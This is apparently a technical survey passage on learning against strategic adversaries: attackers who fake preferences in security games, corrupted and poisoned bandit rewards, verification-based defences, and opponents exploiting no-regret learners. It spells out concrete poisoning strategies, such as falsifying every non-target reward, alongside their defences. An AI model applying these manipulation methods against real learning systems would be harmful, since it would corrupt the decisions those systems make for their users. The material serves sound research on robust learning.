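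Lies don't always hurt the leader, though. The seller in the report game would benefit from pretending that a false report costs it more than 1. It would then never send a false report, and the learner would conclude that it could safely act on every "good" report. As long as the seller kept up the act, it would sell every good product, and the learner would earn 0.75 instead of about 0.70. In their work on imitative deception, Gan and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma in which the follower pretends to enjoy mutual cooperation. A leader that has to commit to a single action then cooperates, and both players end up better off.

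### Committing to a response rule

The defender in the two-target game went wrong by always playing the best strategy against the attacker it seemed to face. Gan and colleagues propose that the defender instead commit to a rule that sets what it will play for each thing it might learn about the attacker, and let the attacker know the rule.

Suppose A is worth either 3 or 1 to the attacker. If the defender infers that A is worth 3, it plays (3/4, 1/4) as before. If it infers that A is worth 1, it covers A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.49, leaving the guard idle 1% of the time. An attacker who truly valued both targets at 1 would then attack B, because its expected payoff is 0.51 from B and 0.50 from A. An attacker imitating those preferences has to attack B too, or its behaviour will reveal the deception. Its true payoff is then 0.51, less than the 0.75 it gets by being honest,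 so it has no reason to pretend.

The idle guard lowers the defender's payoff by 0.01 when A really is worth 1 to the attacker, but the defender's payoff against the other type rises from −1/2 to −1/4.

The defender must apply the reduction selectively. If it also took 0.01 off B after learning that A is worth 3, an honest attacker would switch to B (0.76 against 0.75), and the defender's payoff would fall to −0.76. The rule must also account for every lie the attacker might tell. An attacker who could pretend that A is worth 1.1 would get about 1.43 from a defender that had prepared only for the value 1.

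A simpler approach ignores the attacker's behaviour and plays one strategy against every type. Gan and colleagues compare the approaches in a game where rangers protect two areas from a poacher who is equally likely to be either of two types. The best single strategy earns the rangers an average of 0, and so does trusting the poacher's behaviour. A well-chosen rule earns about 0.25. Gan and colleagues also prove that the best rule under which every type prefers honesty is never worse than the best single strategy.

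### Computing the best rule

Gan and colleagues compare rules by their *efficiency*. For each attacker type, they divide the defender's payoff under the rule by what the defender would earn from an honest attacker of that type. The rule's efficiency is the lowest of these ratios. They use ratios because the worst-case payoff can't show that a rule improves on trusting the attacker. No rule can earn more than the maximin payoff against an attacker whose interests are the opposite of the defender's, and a trusting defender already earns that much.

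Efficiency only makes sense when payoffs are not negative, so in the two-target game we add 1 to each of the defender's payoffs. A trusting defender then gets 0.50 instead of 0.75 against the attacker who values A at 3, an efficiency of two-thirds. The rule with the 0.49 has an efficiency of 0.49/0.50, or 98%.

When the defender has a finite list of possible types, the following algorithm tests whether any rule reaches a given efficiency ξ:

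1. For each type, compute the defender's best commitment against an honest attacker, and the payoff û that it brings.
2. Sort the types from the highest û to the lowest, and take them in that order.
3. For each target, find the lowest coverage that meets two conditions. If this type attacks there, the defender must get at least ξ × û. And no type earlier in the list may gain by imitating this one and attacking there.
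4. Work out which target this type would attack under those coverages, and make that its prescribed response. Then set the coverage of each target to the lower of two figures, the one from step 3 and the one from step 1.
5. Check whether the finished rule reaches ξ. If it doesn't, no rule can.

The defender uses binary search to find the highest possible ξ, repeating the test at each step. The running time is polynomial in the numbers of guards, targets and types. Under the resulting rule, every type does best by being honest.

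When ξ = 1 in the two-target game, the attacker who values A at 3 comes first. It gets the coverage (3/4, 1/4) and an attack on A, which is worth 0.75 to it. For the other type, step 3 requires a coverage of 0.5 on B to protect the defender's payoff and 0.75 on A, because with anything less on A the first type would gain by imitating this one and attacking A. The second type would attack B when facing these coverages, so step 4 prescribes a coverage of (1/2, 1/2) and an attack on B. This is the same as the earlier rule, and the tiny cut in B's coverage makes the attacker choose B.

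The algorithm depends on the simple structure of security games. In general Stackelberg games, finding the most efficient rule is NP-hard. Gan and colleagues show that if the leader instead maximises its average payoff over the types, even a reasonable approximation is NP-hard to find. The problem becomes tractable if the leader may draw at random from several outcomes for each type and considers only rules that make honesty optimal for the follower.

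### A heuristic for an unknown list of types

If the list of types is infinite or unknown, the defender can use a heuristic based on *quantal response*, a model of human players who choose better options more often but not always. The defender plays the coverage it has learned, which usually makes several targets equally good for the attacker, and uses tiny random adjustments to steer the attacker to one of them. It picks target j with a probability proportional to e^(φ × u_d(j)), where u_d(j) is the defender's payoff if the attacker chooses j, and φ controls how strongly the defender favours targets that give it a higher payoff.

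An honest attacker doesn't care which of the tied targets it gets, but an imitator does, because the targets are tied only under its fake payoffs. In the two-target game, pretending that A is worth 1 would now get the imitator each target half the time, for an average payoff of 1.0 instead of 1.5. That is still more than the 0.75 it would get by being honest, so in this game the heuristic reduces the incentive to lie but doesn't remove it.

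Gan and colleagues tested both methods on randomly generated games, for example with 50 targets, 10 guards and 100 attacker types. When all the types were random, a trusting defender did almost as well as one using the best rule. When the list always included the zero-sum type, the trusting defender did much worse. The best rule sometimes did nearly as well as a defender facing an honest attacker, and the heuristic usually fell between the best rule and the trusting defender. An attacker who can pretend to be anything can always imitate the zero-sum type, so the second set of results is the better guide to that case.

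### Deception round by round

In the models so far, the attacker tells one consistent lie and the defender then stops learning. *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) instead models the interaction round by round. The defender knows the probability of each attacker type but not which type it faces. In each round, both sides move at the same time, and the defender then updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, so the attacker weighs what it loses now from a misleading attack against what it will gain later, and the defender accounts for this when interpreting each attack.

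In the last round, the attacker gains nothing more from deception, so it attacks the best target. The earlier rounds can then be solved by working backward. Nguyen and colleagues prove that there is an equilibrium that depends only on the attacker's past choices, not the defender's. This shortens the calculation considerably, but a game with three rounds and five targets still took more than 24 minutes to solve.

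An attack counted as a lie if another target would have given the attacker a higher reward in that round. In simulated games with two types, lying was most common when the defender started out unsure, since one attack does little to change the beliefs of a defender that is nearly certain. Attackers lied more when there were more targets and less when there were more guards. A defender that assumed every attack was honest lost heavily, and one that allowed for deception avoided much of this loss.

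Nguyen and colleagues also examined a version in which the defender commits first in each round. With two targets, two types and one guard, and under some conditions on the payoffs and the defender's strategy, they found an equilibrium in which the attacker is always honest. This is consistent with the earlier two-target example, because there the defender believes whatever the attacker's behaviour suggests, whereas here it plans from the start for an attacker who looks ahead. They describe the result as preliminary and leave open whether it holds with more targets or types.

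Defenders that learn from real attack data tend to trust that data. Nguyen and Sinha (2023), in *Behavioral Learning in Security Games*, study a defender that fits a statistical model to all past attacks after each round and plans its next patrols against that model, a procedure rangers have used against poachers. The attacker is perfectly rational but pretends to make mistakes. In games with 12 targets and four rounds, it earned an average of 1.03 per round when it knew which model the defender used, compared with 0.03 when it didn't manipulate. When it assumed the wrong model, it still earned 0.41 or 0.20, depending on which model the defender used. Over eight rounds the gain per round was smaller, because later lies do less to change what the defender has learned. The paper does not propose a defence against this deception.

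### Reacting late

With each of these lies, the attacker gives up something now so that the defender will later make a commitment that suits the attacker better. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) shows how to make such lies unattractive by delaying the attacker's benefit.

Their follower values a payoff k rounds from now at γᵏ times its face value, where γ is below 1. It may be impatient, or it may doubt that it will still be playing. The leader announces that it will take no account of any response until D rounds later. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, everything the follower could gain from a lie is then worth at most

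γᴰ + γᴰ⁺¹ + γᴰ⁺² + … = γᴰ/(1 − γ).

Call this quantity ε. A follower that sacrificed more than ε in the current round could never earn it back, so its response is always within ε of its true best response. To reach a chosen ε, the leader needs a delay of about

D = H × ln(H/ε), where H = 1/(1 − γ).

H is roughly the number of rounds the follower cares about. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, H is 10 and the delay is 70 rounds.

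In the two-target game the attacker's payoffs run from 0 to 3, so an ε of 0.01 corresponds to 0.03. When the defender covers A 60% of the time, pretending to prefer B would lower the attacker's payoff by 0.6, far more than 0.03. The attacker will lie only if its payoffs from A and B differ by at most 0.03, which happens when the coverage of A is between 0.7425 and 0.7575. The defender's search therefore ends within 0.0075 of the correct coverage.

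The defender should cover A slightly less often than the search suggests, and B slightly more. If it covers A exactly 75% of the time, the attacker may choose B, and the defender gets −0.75. With a shift of 0.02, A is better for the attacker than B by at least 0.05, which is more than the attacker is willing to give up. The defender then gets at least −0.28, compared with −0.25 against an honest attacker and −0.50 against a successful liar.

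Delay therefore lets the leader treat the follower's deception as a statistical problem. The leader needs a learning method that tolerates slightly wrong answers, but it no longer has to work out what the follower might be planning.

### How many questions the defender has to ask

Haghtalab and colleagues provide such a method for security games, called Clinch. It relies on the fact that, among coverages that waste no protection on targets nobody would attack, the best one for the defender gives the attacker the lowest payoff. So if the attacker responds to some coverage by attacking target y, the best coverage must protect y at least as much. If it protected y less, the attacker could attack y and get a higher payoff than under the current coverage, which contradicts that fact.

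Each answer therefore raises the lower limit for one target, less a small allowance for dishonesty. In the two-target game, an attack on A at 60% coverage shows that A needs at least 60%. An attack on B when A has 80% and B has 20% shows that B needs at least 20%. Clinch always queries the centre of the remaining region, so any answer removes a sizeable part of it.

Clinch needs a number of questions proportional to n × log(Cn/δ) to get within δ of the best coverage of n targets, where C measures how steeply the payoffs change with coverage. The best earlier method needed a number that grew as n³, though it found the exact optimum and assumed exactly honest answers. For 50 targets, ignoring constants and other factors, Clinch's count is 50 and the earlier method's is 125,000. Haghtalab and colleagues also show that no method can use many fewer than n × log(1/δ) questions.

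Between questions, the defender can play its best current estimate, and it can ask more precise questions as the estimate improves. Its regret over T rounds is then about n × (log T + H), ignoring logarithmic factors. If it doesn't know γ, it can run several searches side by side with delays of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and combine their results. This raises the regret by a factor of about log T.

The same idea protects a shop that sets prices for a returning customer, who might refuse a fair price in the hope of a lower one. The guarantee is much weaker for general Stackelberg games, where the regret bound is inversely proportional to the volume of a ball that fits inside the set of leader strategies that draw the desired response. This volume can shrink very quickly as the leader's number of actions grows.

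### Opponents who can wait

As γ approaches 1, H and the delay both grow without limit. With γ = 0.999 and ε = 0.01, the leader would have to wait about 11,500 rounds, so it would never use any answers in a game of 10,000 rounds. If the follower doesn't discount the future, no fixed delay is enough in a sufficiently long game. In the two-target game, a successful lie brings the attacker an extra 0.75 in every later round, and these gains eventually exceed any losses during the search. A better method can't remove the problem entirely either. In the pricing problem, earlier results that Haghtalab and colleagues cite imply that regret must grow at least in proportion to H.

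A response rule like the one with the 0.49 can work even against a patient opponent, because lying gives the opponent a lower reward than honesty in every round after the defender has finished learning. However, the defender needs a reliable list of the opponent's possible types.

Albert and Dawkins (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, find that learning raises a leader's average payoff over the possible follower types, even when the follower is free to use any strategy. The improvement doesn't come only from the leader's ability to commit. They use this finding to question how much weight to give pessimistic results such as a well-known one from dynamic pricing, which suggests that a leader can't learn effectively from such a follower. A leader with good estimates of how likely each type is may therefore benefit from learning, even though it has no useful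 guarantee against the worst type.

Another option is to keep the worst-case assumption but limit how much the follower can manipulate, much as a corruption budget limits false rewards. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) does this for a repeated game with quadratic costs and noisy observations, in which the follower knows exactly how the leader learns. For a given manipulation budget, the paper proves a lower bound on regret for a broad class of learning rules. It also shows that a simple rule's regret grows at the same rate as this bound if the follower is approximately rational. In one of its examples, the leader's estimation method is biased, and the follower's manipulation partly corrects the bias and lowers the leader's regret.

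## How should a learner adapt over many rounds of false rewards?

A cap on manipulation also helps when the attacker falsifies rewards directly. A learner that knows the cap can wait to judge an action until it has seen more evidence than the attacker could have faked. But waiting means spending more rounds on bad actions, so researchers study how much true reward the learner must give up for each unit of corruption.

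Lykouris and colleagues introduced the standard model. The attacker knows everything that has happened so far and the probability that the learner will choose each action, but it must alter the rewards before the learner draws its action. The total corruption C is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change to any action's reward in that round.

### Widening the margins

The starting point is an older method called active arm elimination. The learner tries the remaining actions in turn and tracks the average observed reward for each. After n trials of each action, each average has a margin of error of √(L/n), where L = ln(2KT/δ) and δ is the accepted chance that the margins fail. When one action's average is more than two margins above another's, the learner permanently drops the action with the lower average.

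Suppose two actions have true average rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, δ is 0.05, and the run lasts a million rounds, so L is about 18.2. An attacker reports a reward of 0 for the better action and 1 for the worse one. After 73 trials of each, the margin is just below 0.5, so the learner drops the better action. By then the attacker has changed the rewards by only about 88 in total. The learner loses 0.2 in every remaining round, almost 200,000 in all.

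Lykouris and colleagues add C/n to each margin. False rewards that total C can't move an average of n observations by more than C/n, so the true average stays inside the wider margin. With C = 1,000, the margin after 73 trials is about 14, so the learner can't yet tell which action is better. Each of the two averages may be off by a full margin, so the learner is sure to drop the worse action only when the true gap of 0.2 exceeds four margins. If nobody attacks, it usually drops that action when the gap exceeds two margins.

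| Cap C that the learner allows for | Most it can lose if the attacker stays within the cap | Typical loss if nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,460 | 360 |
| 100 | 2,180 | 710 |
| 1,000 | 7,250 | 3,050 |
| 10,000 | 48,400 | 22,900 |

For large C, the worst-case loss in this example approaches 4C for any gap Δ between the actions, because the learner needs about 4C/Δ trials of the worse action and loses Δ on each. Lykouris and colleagues' main bound for this method grows with C/Δ. In *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) proved a tighter bound, in which corruption adds a term of order KC for K actions.

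As the right-hand column shows, a learner that allows for a corruption of 10,000 loses about 22,900 even if there is no attacker. If the actual total corruption exceeds the cap, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Why some loss is unavoidable

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019) give a short proof in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* that no method can avoid a loss of order C. One action always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. In each of the first 2C rounds, the attacker swaps the two rewards with probability 1/2, so the expected corruption is C. During those rounds, each action is equally likely to show a reward of 0 or 1, so the learner can do no better than guess and loses C on average, even if it knows C in advance.

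This proof measures regret in true rewards. Measured in observed rewards, the learner has almost no regret during the attack, because both actions average 0.5. Exp3 keeps its observed regret to about √T at any level of corruption, and it did so in the shop even while the shop was losing real clicks. Gupta and colleagues argue that observed regret is the wrong measure for click fraud and fake reviews, because it credits the learner for doing well on fake feedback.

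Lykouris and colleagues define regret in observed rewards, but they note that their guarantee carries over to true rewards, since the two regrets differ by at most C. They also prove a lower bound on observed regret, but only for learners whose regret grows with log T when the data are clean. Such a learner goes through long stretches in which it hardly tries the worse-looking action. An attacker can make the better action look worse by corrupting every reward before one of those stretches, and the learner then takes a long time to correct its mistake.

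### When the learner doesn't know the cap

A learner that doesn't know C could pick a very high value to be safe, but the table shows how much this hurts performance. Lykouris and colleagues instead run several copies of the elimination method at different speeds.

With two copies and a known C, the slow copy acts with probability 1/C in each round and the fast copy acts otherwise. The attacker must choose its false rewards before it knows which copy will act, so the slow copy receives only one unit of the corruption on average and, with 95% probability, no more than six while it is exploring. Slightly wider margins are enough to handle this. When the slow copy drops an action, the fast copy must drop it too. If nobody attacks, the fast copy quickly settles on the best action and the regret stays close to normal.

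When C is unknown, the learner runs about log₂ T copies (20 for a million rounds), and copy number ℓ acts with probability 2^−ℓ. If C is 1,000, copy 10 acts about once in 1,024 rounds and receives about one unit of corruption, so it and the slower copies are reliable. But copy 10 takes a long time to rule out a bad action, and the faster copies may keep playing that action until it does, so the regret bound is roughly the ordinary regret multiplied by KC.

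Gupta and colleagues replaced this multiplication with an addition. Their algorithm, BARBAR, works in epochs of increasing length and never drops an action permanently. At the start of each epoch, it uses only the previous epoch's data to estimate each action's gap, which is how far the action falls short of the best one. It then plays each action a number of times proportional to 1/gap², in random order. An action that looks bad because of false rewards still gets a few trials in every epoch, so its estimate can recover. The regret is roughly the ordinary regret plus a term of order KC.

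The factor K remains because the attacker can lengthen an epoch. If the attacker makes every action look worthless for an entire epoch, the learner loses everything it had learned about them. It then plays all K actions equally often in the next epoch, which becomes about K times as long. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) fixes the length of each epoch in advance and gives the spare rounds to whichever action did best in the previous epoch. This removes the factor K, so the corruption term is of order C, which matches the lower bound.

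Other methods reach the same order. *Tsallis-INF* (2018) presents a single randomised rule, also called Tsallis-INF, for random, adversarial and corrupted rewards. *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (2021) tightened the rule's bound for some high levels of corruption. Hu and Chen point out that rules of this family must solve an optimisation problem in every round. They also note that researchers usually state such bounds for a different kind of regret, and that converting them can add a term of order C. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) gives a simpler rule whose regret is of order log T + C. Earlier, similarly simple methods had log² T instead of log T, even without corruption.

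The corruption term in Hu and Chen's method also depends on how quickly the learner can react. If the learner must act in M batches and can change its behaviour only between them, the term becomes C × T^(1/(M+3)). Over a million rounds, that is 10C with 3 batches and about 2C with 17. When V learners face the same problem and share their findings, the corruption term for each falls to C/V.

### An attacker who sees the action first

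All the methods for an unknown cap assume that the attacker must commit to its false rewards before the learner randomly draws an action. An attacker who intercepts rewards on their way to the learner already knows which action produced each one. To keep the learner away from the best action, this attacker has to falsify a reward only when the learner tries that action, while an attacker who must commit first has to falsify that action's reward in every round.

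Wang and colleagues prove that this attacker can always cause a loss of order KC, and that widened margins hold the loss to that order if the learner knows C. If the learner doesn't know C, the position is much worse. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) explains why with two actions and no random noise:

1. Action A is worth 1/4 and action B is worth 1/8. A learner whose regret without an attack is at most R can play B at most 8R times, because each play costs 1/8.
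2. Now suppose B is really worth 3/8. Each time the learner plays B, the attacker subtracts 1/4, so that B appears to be worth 1/8.
3. The learner sees exactly what it saw in the first case, so it again plays B at most 8R times. The attack therefore uses at most 8R × 1/4 = 2R of corruption.
4. In every other round the learner plays A and loses 1/8.

If R is 1,000 over a million rounds, a corruption of 2,000 makes the learner lose about 124,000. The lower the learner's regret on clean data, the less corruption an attack needs. A learner that doesn't know the corruption level C must therefore accept higher regret on clean data to be protected. Wang and colleagues' method makes this tradeoff, with regret of order √(KT) + KC². Corruption of about √T is then enough to make its regret proportional to T, whereas an attacker that has to move first needs corruption proportional to T.

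Not knowing the cap can weaken a learner's regret guarantee even when the attacker fixes its whole plan in advance. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026) studies a seller who sets prices and learns from corrupted responses. It proves that, without knowing C, no method can guarantee regret of order C + log T with probability 1 − 1/T for every C. The theorem is about pricing, so it doesn't contradict the bandit results above.

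### Larger problems

Many learners have too many actions to try each one separately, so they describe each action by d features and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of those features. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) considers the hardest version of this problem, in which an adversary chooses the true weights and may change them every round, and the attacker falsifies each reward after seeing the action.

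Methods like Exp3 are vulnerable because they divide each observed reward by the probability of the action, so a reward from an action with a probability of 1% is multiplied by 100. An attacker who waits for those rare draws multiplies the effect of each unit of corruption by the same factor. Di and Gu's algorithm gives each action a radius that limits how far a single observation can move its estimate, however unlikely the action was. Leaving out logarithms, its regret is √(dT log K) + dC, measured in true rewards. For general sets of actions this becomes d√T + dC, where the best earlier result was √(d³T) + dC. With ten features and a million rounds, the part that doesn't depend on C falls from about 32,000 to 10,000. The learner must know C, and for general sets of actions the method takes too much computation to be practical.

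The table compares how much corruption adds to the regret, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| When the attacker acts | Does the learner know C? | What corruption adds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | No | Multiplies ordinary regret by about KC | Lykouris and colleagues |
| Before the draw | No | KC | Gupta and colleagues |
| Before the draw | No | C | Hu and Chen |
| After the draw | Yes | KC | Wang and colleagues |
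| After the draw | No | KC² | Wang and colleagues |
| After the draw, with d features | Yes | dC | Di and Gu |

When the best action also depends on the situation, such as which visitor is on the page, corruption may do more harm. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) proves a regret bound of order √(TD(C + log F)) when at most C of T rounds are corrupt. D measures how hard the problem is to explore, and F is the number of reward models the learner considers. If T is a million and D and log F are both 10, the bound is about 10,000 without corruption and about 32,000 with 90 corrupt rounds. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) extends the theory to ranked lists, which users read from the top until something attracts them.

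Results are also appearing for Markov decision processes. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) covers a learner that must learn how its actions change the state. Apart from a smaller term, the learner's regret is of order U + √(UC), where U grows with log² T and is larger when the best action is only slightly better than the next. With U = 10,000 and C = 1,000,000, the bound is 110,000, well below C. A bound this low is possible only because regret is measured in observed rewards, since Gupta and colleagues' coin-flip example rules it out for true rewards. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) cites a 2024 regret bound of order √T + C for corruption that affects how the state changes.

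### Paying to check rewards

If the attacker can falsify every reward, C is of order T and none of these bounds is useful. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) drops the cap on corruption. In any round, the learner can pay to learn the true reward of the action it has just taken, for instance through an audit or a secure channel. The attacker sees the action and its reward before deciding what to report.

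Rangi and colleagues first show how vulnerable an unprotected learner is when rewards must lie between 0 and 1, a case Jun and colleagues had left open. An attacker who reports 0 for every action except the target defeats any learner whose ordinary regret grows with log T, and the expected corruption also grows only with log T. Against UCB, no attack can succeed with corruption that grows more slowly. In a long enough run, UCB tries every action at least ln(t/2) times in the first t rounds, whatever rewards it sees, which means at least 13 times in the first million rounds.

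The learner can defend itself by exploring and verifying every reward until it has identified the best action, with a 1/T chance of error. From then on it plays only that action and ignores all rewards, so the attacker can no longer influence its choices. The expected number of checks is of order log T/Δ² for each inferior action, and the regret is of order log T/Δ, as it would be without an attacker. Rangi and colleagues also prove that any learner needs about log T checks to restore ordinary regret.

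For the two actions worth 0.6 and 0.4, the elimination rule would typically verify about 5,800 rewards in a million rounds and about 7,600 in a hundred million. But the number of checks depends heavily on the gap between the actions' values. In the shop, where the products' click rates differ by 0.02, the same rule would verify about 580,000 displays, although a margin designed for rare events such as clicks would need fewer.

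This is far less checking than Egashira and colleagues needed for language models, where a perfect checker had to be used at every second step to prevent collapse. Their models kept learning from the faulty checker in between, whereas this learner never uses an unverified reward. But once it commits to the better product, it stops checking, so it won't detect the change if that product goes out of fashion halfway through the run. Rangi and colleagues also describe a version of UCB that spreads its checks over the run, with guarantees of the same order, but it too assumes that the true averages never change.

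With a fixed budget of B checks and no limit on the attacker, the worst-case regret is at least of order T√(K/B). For two actions, a million rounds and 10,000 checks, that is about 14,000, ten times the √(KT) typical of the worst case without an attacker. This is consistent with needing only log T checks, because the worst case here includes gaps too small for B checks to detect. If each check counts as one unit of regret, the combined total of checks and regret in the worst case is at least of order T^(2/3), here 10,000.

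A learner can also use a limited number of checks against a limited attacker. Rangi and colleagues' Secure-BARBAR uses verified averages to restrict how far BARBAR's later estimates can stray. The corruption term is the smaller of C and T/√B, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on K. With B = 10,000 checks in T = 1,000,000 rounds, it stops growing once C passes about 10,000. This version requires the attacker to act before the learner draws its action.

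### When the attacker learns too

The methods so far protect the learner against any attacker of a given strength, so they don't use what the learner may know about how the attacker works. The inverse worst-case defence of Banihashem and colleagues uses such knowledge, but it needs a setting for the largest margin by which the attacker might put its target policy ahead. They left open how to choose that setting when the attacker adapts to it. Nika and colleagues let both sides learn their settings over T rounds.

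Each round has six steps:

1. The attacker picks a margin ε from a list, and the learner independently picks a setting θ from the same list. Both choose at random, with probabilities that they have learned.
2. The environment produces a new table of true rewards.
3. The attacker makes the smallest change to the table that puts its target policy ahead by ε. It has no corruption budget.
4. The learner sees the poisoned table and computes the best worst-case policy on the assumption that the margin was θ.
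5. The learner finds out the true score of that policy. The attacker sees the policy, θ and the learner's probabilities.
6. Both update their probabilities.

The learner uses Exp3 to update the probability of choosing each of its D settings, treating each setting as an action and its true score as the reward. This version of Exp3 also picks a setting uniformly at random with a small probability.

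Regret compares the learner's total true score with that of the best fixed setting in hindsight, facing the same sequence of attacks. It is at most of order √(TD ln D), and no learner with this feedback can do better than order √(TD). For D = 20 settings and T = 10,000 rounds, the upper bound is about 770 before constants, or 0.077 per round. More information doesn't change the dependence on T. Nika and colleagues prove that, if an adversary chooses the true rewards, regret can still reach order √(T log D) even when the learner sees the whole true reward table and the attacker's probabilities after each round.

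With that extra information, the learner can do better if the true reward tables are independent draws from a fixed distribution. It can then work out how every setting would have done against every margin, keep a running average for each pair, and use the averages to predict the next round. The bound depends on how much the attacker's probabilities move from round to round:

| Attacker's behaviour | Order of the learner's regret | Value at T = 10,000, before constants and logarithms |
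|---|---|---|
| Always uses the same margin | log T | 9 |
| Learns by Hedge, a relative of Exp3 that sees the payoff of every choice | T^(1/4) | 10 |
| Learns by one of a family of faster methods | T^(1/3) | 22 |
| Any behaviour, with Exp3 as the learner's rule | √T | 100 |

The faster rates require the attacker to change gradually. If the attacker jumps to a different margin in every round, the bound for the new method returns to order √T.

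### What happens if the defence ignores the attack?

Nika and colleagues also ask whether the learner really needs a model of the attack, and they answer with two small examples.

In one example, a learner ignores the poisoned table and relies on the true rewards of past rounds. There are two actions, and in each round a coin flip decides which is worth 1 and which is worth 0. Past rounds reveal nothing about the next flip, so this learner earns 0.5 per round on average. A learner that can undo the attack knows the current rewards and earns 1 per round. Over T rounds, the difference averages T/2.

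In the other, the learner studies the poisoned table but doesn't know which of two attacks produced it. The true rewards of three actions are either (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) or (0.5, 0.3, 0.7), with equal probability, and the attacker turns both into (0.5, 0.7, 0.3). A learner that knows which attack was used can always earn 0.7. One that doesn't know can do no better than choose the first action, which earns 0.6 on average, so it loses at least 0.1 per round. The paper's proof gives a loss of 0.55 per round, which doesn't follow from its own calculations, but its conclusion that the loss is proportional to the number of rounds, T, is correct.

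Both examples depend on true rewards that change unpredictably from round to round. If the rewards stayed the same, a learner could ignore the poisoned table and find the best policy from its past true scores. The learner needs a model of the attack only when the poisoned table contains information about the current round that it can't get elsewhere.

### Three simulated environments

The experiments use three environments from Banihashem and colleagues' work, with 20 settings from 0 to 0.95. The attacker cares far more about enforcing its target than about keeping its changes small.

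| | Bandit | Navigation | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| States and actions | 1 and 7 | 9 and 2 | 18 and 4 |
| Deterministic policies | 7 | 512 | About 69 billion |
| True score of the best policy | 10 | 0.45 | −0.70 |
| True score of the attacker's target | 3 | −0.26 | −1.75 |
| Rounds until the method for random rewards settled | Under 100 | Under 100 | About 30 |

The paper's text gives the bandit target a score of 2.5, but its list of rewards gives 3.

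Nika and colleagues tested the case where the true rewards could change arbitrarily, running 10,000 rounds in each of three environments. Regret levelled off in all three with the Exp3 defence, but grew steadily for a learner with no defence and for one that always used θ = 0.5. A fixed setting fails because the defence works well only if θ is at least as large as the attacker's margin, and an attacker that learns can find a margin above 0.5.

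In the navigation task, Nika and colleagues also tested a learner that ignored the poisoned rewards and ran Exp3 directly on the 512 policies. Its regret began to level off only near the end. The bound suggests this is because replacing 20 settings with 512 policies raises √(D ln D) from about 8 to 57, which makes learning much slower. They didn't try this comparison in the grid, which has 69 billion policies. They also omitted it for the bandit, because the direct method has the advantage when there are only seven actions. The defence is therefore most valuable when there are far more policies than settings.

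### Where would a true score come from?

The scheme depends on its fifth step, where the learner finds out how well its policy really did. The no-free-lunch theorem rules out a useful guarantee without outside knowledge of this kind. Rangi and colleagues' learner also needs the truth, but when the gap between actions is large, it needs it in only a small share of rounds, while Nika and colleagues' learner needs it in every round.

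A single total is easier to obtain than a full set of true rewards. The shop can't tell which clicks are real, but at the end of each week it can add up the payments customers made and didn't reverse. That total could serve as the true score of the week's policy if real clicks and sales rise and fall together. A delivery company can compare a routing policy's reported travel times with the fuel its vehicles used. In a simulator or a laboratory test, the designer can measure the score directly.

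With one score per week, 10,000 rounds would take 192 years. 100 rounds would take almost two years. The methods that settled that fast also needed the full table of true rewards and the attacker's probabilities. A designer could get more scores by dividing customers into groups and running a different setting on each, but smaller groups give noisier totals.

The seller of B could also manipulate the score by buying its own product to raise the shop's weekly takings. This would cost the seller little if the shop returned most of the price as the seller's share of the sale. The shop could instead count only its own commission as the true score, so that each fake sale would at least earn the shop the amount it added to the score.

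## Which learning rules can an opponent exploit through ordinary play?

When the seller of B buys its own product, the shop earns a real commission, so the seller influences what the shop learns without falsifying any reward. The same is possible in any repeated game, because the learner's rewards depend on both players' moves. An attacker who knows the learning rule can choose each move partly for its effect on what the learner will do later.

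In the security games, the learner committed to a strategy and the attacker responded by faking its preferences. Here the attacker leads, and the learner adapts to what it has seen.

### What any no-regret learner concedes

An attacker's Stackelberg value is its payoff per round in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium with the attacker as leader. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that the attacker can get an average payoff as close to this value as it likes against any no-regret learner, provided that the learner has no action that some mixture of its other actions always matches or beats.

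The attacker plays its Stackelberg strategy in every round, adjusted slightly so that the desired response is strictly better for the learner than any other. A no-regret learner then chooses other responses in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero. Reward poisoning has the same effect, but it relies on false rewards rather than the attacker's own play.

In a zero-sum game, an attacker can't do better than V in the long run against a low-regret learner, because the learner loses whatever the attacker earns above V, and that loss counts as regret. Low regret doesn't impose this limit in general-sum games.

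### Exploiting a running total

Deng and colleagues show this with a game in which the learner has three actions. In the version below, the first number in each cell is the attacker's payoff and the second is the learner's.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The attacker profits only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But if the attacker commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the attacker loses 2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 against Right. It always gets 0 when the learner plays Left, so its Stackelberg value is 0.

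Suppose the learner always picks the action that would have earned it the most so far. The attacker plays Top for 500 rounds, then Bottom for 500.

| Rounds | Attacker plays | Learner plays | Attacker earns | Learner's totals for Left, Middle and Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50, −500, 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | 0, −450, 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | −450, 0, 0 |

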